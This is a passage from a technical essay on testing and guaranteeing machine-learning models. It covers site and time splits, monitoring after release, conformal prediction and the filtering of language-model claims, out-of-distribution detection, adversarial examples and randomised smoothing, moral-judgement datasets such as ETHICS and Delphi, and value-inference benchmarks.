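The easiest check is to divide the existing test set by site and report each score separately. This would have shown that the pneumonia detector's combined score of 0.931 was misleading. A stricter check is to leave each site out of training in turn and test on it. Two other useful checks are to calculate the score a model could get from the site alone, as Zech and colleagues did, and to test whether a network can recognise the site from the input. If it can, and disease rates differ between sites, the model could use the site as a shortcut, although it may not.

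Dividing data by site can also be too coarse. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish every emergency X-ray from every ward X-ray. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates. The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images by hand.

A split by time trains a model on older cases and tests it on newer ones. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on images from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a set from the same institution that extended almost a year longer. Such a test shows how quickly a model's performance has declined so far, but can't predict the effect of a new scanner or a new variant of a disease.

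Splitting test results by group, which revealed the 56% figure for toxic comments, can detect failures only in groups that are recorded in the data and have enough examples. In D'Amour and colleagues' skin-disease data, one skin type had only 109 images, too few to tell real differences between models from chance.

Stress tests deliberately change the inputs. The developer can blur images, or alter one detail that should not matter and check whether the answer changes. For the sentence models, D'Amour and colleagues replaced "a doctor" with "a man" or "a woman". For a warning system, the most important test is to remove from its inputs everything recorded after a professional first suspected the problem.

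Stress tests can only find problems that somebody thought of. Passing one is also little evidence that a model will pass another, since D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the results of different tests. Koh and colleagues warn that models which withstand artificial changes to images may not withstand real ones.

External validation tests the finished model at places that contributed nothing to its development. It can catch shortcuts that nobody suspected, as it did in Indiana, but one good result is weak evidence about the next hospital. Suppose four hospitals, drawn at random from all those that might use the model, each find it good enough. If we treat each hospital as one test case, the exact bound for error-free tests shows, at 95% confidence, that the model could still fail at up to 53% of hospitals. With 20 hospitals the bound falls to 14%, and 59 are needed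 to bring it below 5%. These bounds assume a random sample, which the hospitals that publish validations hardly are.

If each hospital trains its own version of a model, as with Epic's second model, each version needs its own test. A hospital can at first record its model's scores without showing them to staff, so that alerts can't influence the outcomes used to test the model.

### Monitoring after release

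A hospital that tests every week whether the error rate has risen, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, build on a method that avoids this. Before release, the developer computes an upper bound U on the model's original error rate and chooses a tolerance ε. After release, the monitor keeps updating a lower bound L on the average error rate since release, which has to hold at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes off when

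L > U + ε

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. This holds however the population changes, as long as the cases are independent.

The average error rate since release reacts slowly to a sudden change. Suppose U + ε is 5%, and the error rate is 3% for 100 days and then jumps to 13%. With the same number of cases each day, the average needs another 25 days to reach 5%, and the lower bound takes longer still. Restarting the monitor regularly shortens the delay, but the permitted chance of a false alarm then has to cover all the restarts.

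Labels may also arrive late or depend on the model's output. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only after receiving antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis that nobody treated did not count. The share of patients counted as having sepsis stayed about the same after the new model came into use, which suggests the alerts had little effect on the labels.

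Schirmer and colleagues also offer a monitor that needs no new labels. It flags predictions the model is unsure about. Some flagged predictions are correct (false alarms), and some errors are not flagged (missed errors). The error rate is therefore the share of all predictions that are flagged, minus the share that are false alarms, plus the share that are missed errors. The method assumes that the share of false alarms has risen since the old data by no more than the current share of missed errors. The current error rate is then at least the share flagged now minus the old share of false alarms. If false alarms made up 4% of the old predictions and the monitor now flags 15%, the error rate is at least 11%.

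This monitor can miss confident errors, which shortcuts are likely to cause. If a pneumonia detector has learned that images from a certain scanner are nearly always healthy, it may confidently clear sick patients when the hospital moves that scanner to intensive care. The share of flagged cases then barely changes. To catch this, the hospital needs doctors to keep labelling a random sample of all cases, including high-confidence ones.

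## Guarantees for single inputs and for inputs chosen to cause errors

A hospital can learn from monitoring how often its model is wrong, but a doctor has to make decisions about individual patients. A short list of diagnoses that very probably includes the right one may help her more than a single diagnosis and an error rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, produces such lists from any trained model.

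### Sets of answers

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it for a model that gives each possible label a probability. Each calibration example's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 900th smallest score as the threshold. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score, one minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

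Suppose a model sorts scanned pages into letters, invoices, forms and memos, and the threshold is 0.85. The method returns every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a page 0.70 for "invoice", 0.22 for "form" and little for the rest, the method returns "invoice" and "form". If it gives another page 0.97 for "letter", the method returns only "letter".

The set contains the correct label exactly when that label's score is no higher than the threshold. Put the new example's score together with the 999 others. If all 1,000 examples are independent draws from one population, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (leaving ties aside). It is below the threshold if its rank is 900 or lower, and the probability of that is 900/1,000, or 90%. In general, with n calibration scores and a permitted share of misses α, the threshold is the k-th smallest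 score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and

P[the set contains the correct label] = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the model, so even a useless model reaches 90% coverage, though its prediction sets must include most of the labels.

The "+ 1" matters when calibration examples are scarce. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports a test with 25 calibration examples and a target of 90%. A threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores achieved 85%. The conformal rule, which leaves one of the 25 scores beyond the threshold, achieved 92%, matching the formula's 24/26. With fewer than nine examples, the only way to guarantee 90% is to return every label.

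The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs. The coverage a developer gets from one set of about 1,000 calibration examples is typically between 88% and 92%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the developer would need to use roughly the 915th smallest of the 999 scores instead of the 900th.

### Coverage within groups

If 80% of a factory's parts are blue and 20% are red, a method with 100% coverage on the blue parts and 50% on the red ones has 90% coverage overall. Coverage can also differ between labels. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a method that always returns "healthy" has 99% coverage but misses every patient with pneumonia.

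Separate calibration solves both problems. For the parts, the developer computes one threshold from the blue examples and another from the red ones. With 199 red examples, the red threshold is the 180th smallest of their scores. For diagnoses, nobody knows the correct label when the patient arrives, so the method compares the score for "pneumonia" with the scores of calibration patients who had pneumonia, and the score for "healthy" with the scores of those who were healthy. Only about ten of 999 random patients would have pneumonia, which is barely enough for a 90% threshold, so the hospital would have to collect more.

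The choice of score also affects which groups of inputs are covered well. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover difficult groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They also describe a score that adds up the labels' probabilities, from the most probable label down to the correct one. This score tends to produce larger sets for difficult inputs but does not guarantee coverage in any particular group.

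### Why no method can cover every input

Separate thresholds for groups still don't guarantee a patient 90% coverage for her own exact measurements. No useful method can guarantee this for every population. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014), and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short version.

Suppose a method has this guarantee, and no exact input ever occurs twice in the population. For any input x and any outcome y, we can alter the population so that one case in ten million is x with outcome y. Every case with input x then has outcome y, so the method must include y in its range for x at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 examples from the altered population have at most a one in 10,000 chance of including such a case. Otherwise they look like examples from the original population, so the method must include y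 almost 90% of the time there too. Because the added case can be made as rare as we like, the figure for the original population must in fact be at least 90%. Since y could be anything, the range for x must include each possible outcome at least 90% of the time. A method that ignored the data and returned a range containing every outcome 90% of the time, and an empty range otherwise, would do just as well.

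This applies even when the real population is smooth, because the method's guarantee must also hold for populations that are not. A developer therefore has to either assume something about the population or accept coverage in groups.

Groups can overlap, so a patient may belong to the women, the under-35s and the people with similar blood values. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group that is large enough in the calibration data, and give each patient the highest threshold among her groups. The ranges stay close to the best possible of this type if the collection of groups has a low VC dimension compared with the number of examples. If the groups are "everyone within some distance of a given patient", the VC dimension is the number of measurements plus one, which is manageable for ten blood values and thousands of patients. But with 1,000 examples and 2,001 or more measurements,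 no method that relies only on exchangeability can do essentially better than aiming for a much lower average miss rate. A small colour photograph consists of more than 100,000 numbers, so similarity between raw pixels is not a workable way to define such groups.

### Filtering the claims of a language model

When a language model answers an open question, there is no fixed list of labels to choose from. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted conformal prediction to this case by removing doubtful claims from an answer instead of adding labels to a set. As *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes it, their method splits the answer into factual claims, gives each a risk score, and keeps the claims that score at or below a threshold.

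To calibrate the filter, a developer could take 999 answers and mark every claim as true or false. For each answer, the developer notes the lowest risk score of any false claim, because the threshold must be below that score to remove all the false claims. If the developer sets the threshold just below the 100th smallest of these 999 scores, then by the ranking argument a new filtered answer has a 90% chance of containing no false claim. An answer with every claim removed also counts as a success, so the developer needs to measure how much useful content is left.

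The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if a scoring function rates it as supported by a reference text, and that function may itself be a trained model. If the function rates false claims as supported, the 90% includes them.

Another approach keeps whole answers. The developer samples several, and a verifier scores each one. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes the standard guarantee that, with 90% probability, the answers that pass a threshold include at least one correct answer. The user still has to work out which answers are correct. Because the standard method applies one threshold to all prompts, this probability can be much lower on difficult prompts than on easy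 ones.

Recent tests show how much these methods depend on suitable calibration data. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) filtered the answers of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a threshold calibrated on claims written by GPT-4. The share of answers that met the standard sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by removing many correct claims. The study of citations found the same weakness in a filter that flags unsupported citations for human review. Recalibrating the filter on unsupported citations from the setting where it was used restored the guarantee, but reviewers then had to check more genuine citations. A developer who switches to another language model should therefore calibrate again.

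### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain when its confidence is low and leave the case to a person. The developer then wants a bound on the error rate among the cases the model answers. Angelopoulos and Bates get this bound by starting with a very strict confidence threshold and gradually lowering it. At each step they apply the exact binomial bound to the calibration cases above the threshold, and they stop before the bound exceeds the target error rate.

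Suppose a developer wants an error rate of at most 5% and has 10,000 calibration cases. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9, it answers 7,000 cases with 210 errors, and the upper bound on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3.4%. With a threshold of 0.8, it answers 8,000 cases with 380 errors. The observed error rate is 4.75%, but the bound is about 5.2%, so the developer keeps the threshold of 0.9 and the model declines 30% of cases. The developer doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because they fixed the order of the thresholds beforehand and stop at the first failure. They can choose an unsafe threshold only if the bound fails at the first unsafe threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

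This bound is also an average, taken over the cases the model answers. The model may still be confidently wrong about a whole group, so the developer should check the answered cases by group too. Abstention also shifts work to people. If the model abstains on most red parts, the factory still needs people to inspect those parts.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

Low confidence is a poor guide when an input is unlike anything in the training data, so many systems add a detector that flags such inputs. Conformal calibration can limit the detector's false alarms. The developer scores a set of ordinary inputs for strangeness, uses the scores to set a threshold, and flags new inputs that score above it. Angelopoulos and Bates did this for toxic comments, calibrating only on harmless ones. Their method was guaranteed to flag at most 10% of harmless comments, and in their test it caught 70% of the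 toxic ones. The 70% is not guaranteed, because it depends on which toxic comments people write.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the most popular detectors have a deeper flaw, which is that they don't measure whether an input comes from a different population than the training data. These detectors use a classifier trained only on ordinary inputs. Some measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the label, and others measure whether its internal features for the input are far from those for the training data. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever separates the two, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane happens to share the features it uses to recognise dogs.

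In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a feature-based detector then had to flag pictures of dogs. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed features that separate dogs from cats. Li and colleagues also tested uncertainty-based detectors with 14 models trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the detectors accepted on average more than 60% of the unusual ones. They also wrongly flagged ordinary ImageNet pictures that show several objects, because such pictures make the classifier uncertain.

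The usual remedies help only in part:

- Larger models learn richer features, but progress is slow. Even for the largest network tested, a classifier trained to separate the features of ordinary and unusual images had an AUC more than 0.05 short of perfect on a difficult test.
- Ensembles flag inputs on which several models disagree. With more ordinary training data the models agree more, even on inputs unlike any of that data.
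- Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of strange images improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which the network should have handled.
- An extra "anything else" class works for inputs similar to its training examples. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and "anything else" from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles as something else, but not hamsters.

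Theoretical results are more encouraging, but they depend on assumptions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that learning to detect unusual inputs from ordinary inputs alone can be impossible even if the two never overlap. It becomes possible if a known minimum distance separates them, or if they do not overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly. This fits the experiments, because dogs and cats may be far apart as pictures and still lie close together in the features of a network that was never trained to tell them apart.

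Li and colleagues' argument is strongest against treating a detector as proof that no unfamiliar input will get through. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid errors may be glad when a detector flags an X-ray that is ordinary but ambiguous. It may also prefer a model that works on images from a new scanner to a detector that rejects them all. But the hospital can't claim a detection rate for kinds of input on which it has never tested the detector.

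### Errors close to correctly handled inputs

All these guarantees fail if somebody chooses the input to cause an error, because the input is then no longer a random draw from the population. Someone looking for a failure may find one easily even if it almost never occurs by chance. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a model to make an error. The change can be too small for people to notice.

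A model can have a low error rate even if almost every input is close to one it gets wrong. Suppose an image consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), each varying independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model is wrong only on images more than 2.33 units from the centre in one particular direction. Its error rate is then 1%. Yet half of all images are within 2.33 units of the region where the model fails, while a typical image is √150,528, or 388, units from the centre. Moving an image by 0.6% of that distance can therefore cause an error. A random change of the same size would hardly ever do so, because it moves the image only about 0.006 units in the direction that matters. An ordinary test set would show 99% accuracy without revealing how close the errors are.

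Attackers can usually find such changes for ordinary image networks, even though real images are not made up of independent numbers. If they know the model, they can calculate which small changes to the input increase its loss, much as training calculates which changes to the weights reduce it. The best-known defence, adversarial training, generates such inputs during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes it as the most successful defence of its kind at the time, but notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A defence that withstands one attack may therefore still fail against another.

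### Certifying a radius around an input

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. It makes many copies of the input, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If the model gives that answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues prove that no change smaller than

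r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and r is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst possible model that gives the original answer on 99% of noisy copies. When an attacker shifts the input, noisy copies far out in the direction of the shift become more common. The shift therefore does most harm if the 1% of copies with other answers are the ones furthest out in that direction. This means the worst model has a flat boundary 2.33σ from the input, as in the example with a 1% error rate. After a shift of length s, the distance to the boundary is 2.33σ − s, and the original answer's share of the vote is Φ(2.33 − s/σ). With σ = 0.5, that share is 63% after a shift of 1.0 and falls to one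 half at 1.16. For any other model with the same 99%, the original answer keeps at least as large a share.

Nobody can run the model on all possible noisy copies, so p must be a lower confidence bound on the share of the vote. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the exact bound at 99.9% confidence is about 97.6%, and the radius is 0.99. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius with this noise level is at most about 1.9.

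The base network must also be accurate on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. The table shows their results on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the answer is correct and no change smaller than the given size can alter it.

| Size of change | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
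| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.0 could turn one value from black to white or alter 1,000 values by 8/255 each. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. These figures date from 2019 and are for a ResNet-50 network. The method works with any network, so using one that handles noise better would raise the figures.

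For changes up to 0.5, the model was certifiably right on 49% of 500 pictures. After allowing for the choice among three noise levels, the exact binomial bound shows with 95% confidence that the share in the whole population of such pictures is at least about 44%. This bound applies to any attacker who changes randomly drawn pictures by up to 0.5, but not to one who also chooses which picture to start from.

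Certification is slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies. Returning an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the method then abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker could force the system to abstain, without making it answer wrongly, by changing a picture to split the vote.

Smoothing can guarantee that a model's answer to a single input will stay the same under small changes to that input. This requires no assumption about the population, because the guarantee concerns only the model's own answer. That answer may be wrong, and whether it is right still depends on labelled examples.

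The shape of the protected region is also a limitation. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote alone can't certify anything beyond a round region. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify other shapes, but the developer still has to decide which changes to guard against. Zhao notes that natural changes in the data need not match those a robustness guarantee assumes. If brighter factory lighting raises every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 10 of 255 levels, the new picture is a distance of about 15 from the original. That is five times the largest radius in the table, though an inspector would hardly notice the difference.

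## Training on moral judgements and preferences

A label can also be a moral judgement. Researchers collect short descriptions of what somebody did, ask people whether it was wrong, and train a model on the answers. The earlier bounds still hold, because they only concern agreement with the labels. At best, a bound shows that the model will usually agree with these annotators on new cases like the ones they labelled.

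For scanned pages, agreement with the labels is often good enough, since anyone who doubts a label can check whether the page is an invoice. For moral cases, asking more annotators only gives a better estimate of what annotators think. If they all share a prejudice, a model can reproduce it in every test case and still have an error rate of zero.

### Cases on which people agree

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. It has five parts, four of them based on theories or concepts from moral philosophy. The table shows the scores, in percent, of ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model they tested. For the hard test, they filtered the examples to remove superficial cues that give away the answer.

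| Part | What the model has to decide | Guessing | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for unequal treatment, or for deserving something? | 6.3 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| Duties | Is this a reasonable excuse, or a duty that comes with this role? | 6.3 | 64.1 | 37.2 |
| Virtues | Does this character trait fit the behaviour? | 8.2 | 64.1 | 37.8 |
| Well-being | Which of two situations is more pleasant? | 50.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
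| Commonsense | Was this clearly wrong? | 50.0 | 85.1 | 59.0 |

In the first three parts, a model scores on a group of related examples only if it gets all of them right, so guessing does very badly.

Scores have risen a lot since 2020, though recent studies use different samples and scoring rules. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports 94.6% for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt and 96.0% with the best of several prompting strategies. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 82% for the newer GPT-5, but it used 100 examples, so chance alone gives a standard deviation of about four points. On *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, GPT-4o was right on over 90% of commonsense cases but only 44.5% of the groups of virtue examples. Much of that difference could come from the scoring, because a model that is right on 85% of single examples, with independent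 errors, gets all five examples in a group right only 44% of the time.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the clear-cut cases may no longer distinguish the leading models. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels. Above that level, a higher score may just mean that a model matches the original annotators' views more closely.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi, a model that responds to a short description of an act with a verdict such as "it's rude" (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They combined existing datasets, including part of ETHICS, into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million judgements, and fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion weights on it.

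In the main test, three crowdworkers rated each of 1,000 answers Delphi gave to cases it had not trained on, and a majority accepted 92.8% of the answers. The exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence that such a majority would reject at most about 8.7% of Delphi's answers to Norm Bank cases. GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt, so much of its deficit probably came from lacking examples of the kind of answer the annotators expected. The researchers also generated many Norm Bank entries by rule, for example by turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into its opposite. If such variants appear in both the training and test data, they inflate the score, as near-duplicates did in Larson and Leach's documents.

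A language model seems to need few labels for this task. Delphi reached 86.9% in an automatic test with only 0.1% of the Norm Bank and 93.2% with all of it, so a thousand times as much data only about halved the error. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used no human labels for training. Their method searches for a consistent set of verdicts that the model can easily predict from one another. They then fine-tuned four open models, each on the verdicts it had produced. On about 2,000 Norm Bank examples, this worked roughly as well as fine-tuning on human labels. These models had apparently learned most of the annotators' views from ordinary text, and fine-tuning mainly got them to apply those views.

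Delphi handled many compound cases well. Its verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing one to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing one to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 cases with such added context, and the context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%.

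Visitors to the public demo, who entered more than four million queries, soon found worse failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on children's Christmas presents "okay" and spending $15 billion "wasteful". Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi also had trouble with unlawful acts. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Some visitors were trying to provoke bad answers, so their queries came from a very different population than the test cases, and the 92.8% did not apply to those queries.

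Small changes of wording also affected Delphi's answers. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of these statements, but with only 0.2% when the wording was "should have the right". The difference is partly one of meaning, since the first version can be read as a claim about how the world is. Later models have a similar weakness. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

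### The critics and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to training models to make moral judgements, however accurate the models are. They argue that such a model can at best reproduce what a poll of its annotators would have found at the time. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight comes close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check, but moral opinions have no such check. Talat and colleagues point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, and that a model trained on their judgements could learn those prejudices.

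They also criticise the labels for mixing morality with other things. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is health advice. They further object that a moral verdict is always a claim about what people ought to do, so Delphi sets norms even if its makers only meant to describe them, and nobody can argue with it or hold it to account.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, accept part of this. In 2021 they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, but in the journal version they write that its predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers" at that rate. They describe those workers as mostly educated, white and American. They defend mixing labels about moral and social norms by citing psychologists who find no clear boundary between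 the two. They also say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

Jiang and colleagues take their answer to shared prejudice from the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed looking for patterns in people's judgements and later added that principles of justice should correct them. They first had annotators correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and trained it on the results. This reduced Delphi's disagreement with human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a version that combines Delphi's verdicts on a case, its parts and its paraphrases with rules such as "do not kill", and chooses the verdict that fits them best. This version did 3.7% better on morally extreme queries from the demo and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

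The rules make it easier to see why the system gives an answer and to change it. But somebody has to choose them, so they don't settle whose judgement should count. The objection that every verdict sets a norm seems too strong for a model that is used as an opinion poll. But it applies to a model that decides what another system may say or do, and Jiang and colleagues list such uses among Delphi's successes.

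### When annotators disagree

Suppose 60% of a population thinks an act is wrong and 40% thinks it is fine. The majority label is "wrong", the same as if everyone thought the act was wrong. A model that learns this label perfectly has an error rate of zero on such cases, even though its answer contradicts the view of 40% of the population.

With few annotators, the label is also unreliable. If 60% of a population judges an act wrong, three people drawn at random from it will produce a majority for "wrong" only 65% of the time, and two such panels will agree with each other only 54% of the time. Discarding cases on which annotators disagree would still leave many of these cases in the data. Alizadeh and colleagues mention agreement among four of five annotators as one of the thresholds used for ETHICS, and a case with a 60/40 split would pass it 42% of the time.

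Filtering the examples also limits which questions the claim covers. Hendrycks and colleagues left out moral dilemmas, and kept longer stories from an internet forum only if at least 95% of voters agreed. If 30% of users' questions are contested, a model with 95% accuracy on the rest could agree with the majority on anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5% of all questions. The models in the 2020 study were also bad at recognising contested cases. Using their uncertainty to separate about 1,000 contested cases from clear ones gave an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.69.

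An alternative is to train on the distribution of answers. If p is the probability that the model gives to "wrong", the loss for the 60/40 case is

loss = −0.6 · ln p − 0.4 · ln(1 − p)

If 60% of annotators give one verdict on a case and 40% give the other, a model trained on those shares has a loss of −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the majority verdict. This loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at p = 0.99. If the model were trained only on the majority label, the loss would be −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1 and so pushes the model towards certainty. The developer doesn't have to calculate the shares, because treating each annotator's verdict as a separate example gives the same average loss. Five verdicts on a single case give a poor estimate of the split, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, but the model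 can learn from many similar cases.

To test a model that predicts what share of people will call an act wrong, the developer should collect new verdicts and check whether about 60% of them are "wrong" in the cases where the model predicts 60%. A high error rate on individual verdicts isn't necessarily a sign of failure, because when people split 60/40 on a case, even a perfect model can't predict a random person's verdict more than 60% of the time. To calculate a bound, the developer should use the number of cases as the sample size instead of the number of verdicts, just as they would count videos instead of frames.

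The distribution of labels still doesn't show who disagrees. A 60/40 split could occur within every age group, or all the older annotators could choose one label and all the younger ones the other. Recording each annotator's group and giving it to the model as an input preserves this information if every group has enough annotators. The developer still has to decide what the system should do with a 60/40 case, such as report the split or leave the decision to a person.

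Expert labels have problems of their own. In MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover, and leading models' answers covered only about 60–75% of them. Zhu and Lazar argue that the test causes much of this shortfall. When they asked three leading models to write such lists, the models included 84–89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and that rewriting these lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. However, the small and much older Mistral 7B included 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weakens the first result. It may be easy to list relevant points and harder to weigh them against each other.

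### A value or a surface feature

Many systems learn from people's choices between options instead of from verdicts, and the same choices can have several explanations. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learns from these choices could recommend other doctors who explain treatments well, or just other family doctors.

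The benchmark tests whether language models attribute a user's choices to values or to surface features. It uses 11 values, such as avoiding harm, justice and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal language. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user between two AI assistants. The user always prefers the assistant with a certain value, and that assistant always has a certain surface feature too. The model then predicts which assistant the user would choose when the surface features are swapped.

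| | One assistant | The other assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Examples: the user always picks the first | avoids harm, formal | promotes justice, informal |
| Test: which would the user pick? | avoids harm, informal | promotes justice, formal |

A model follows the value if it picks the assistant that avoids harm, and the surface feature if it picks the formal one. Random guessing would follow the value half the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta 12,000 such questions each. On average, the models followed the value 30% of the time, and every model did so less than half the time.

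Adding more examples made almost no difference. The rate was 0.31 for the shortest prompts and 0.30 for the longest. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. The rate varied more between values, from well below average for keeping promises to 0.51 for tradition. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33.

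The rate at which the models follow the value measures their inductive bias rather than their accuracy, because both explanations fit every example, as with the mangoes whose stickers always matched their softness. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. The test with an explicit instruction is more informative, since the instruction removes the doubt about which explanation to use. The models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, which suggests that they have trouble working out the value from the choices.

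People might also have trouble inferring a value from examples alone. In one check, participants who were told which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of cases. In another, they matched the options to their values and surface features with 98% accuracy. Both checks show that the options express the intended values, but neither tested this kind of inference, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30.

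The benchmark appears to have no independent replication or published criticism yet, and the nine models date from April 2025 or earlier. The examples were also given only in the prompt, so they did not change the models' weights. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning would give a different result.

They also tested only the worst case, in which the value and the surface feature always occur together. Someone collecting preferences can often avoid this by including choices between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that doesn't. If the user picks the informal one, a preference for formal language can no longer explain all the choices.

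## Training language models on examples of good conduct

Fine-tuning has a more lasting effect on a model than the prompts in the Deep Value Benchmark could have, and developers often fine-tune on demonstrations. A demonstration is a labelled example whose input is a prompt and whose label is a whole answer that somebody considers good. Nobody can write demonstrations for every situation a model will be used in, so their value depends on how the model behaves in the situations they leave out.

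### Demonstrations and rewards

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same kind of loss as learning to predict text. If the model gives the demonstrated answer y the probability π(y | x) after the prompt x, then

loss = −ln π(y | x)

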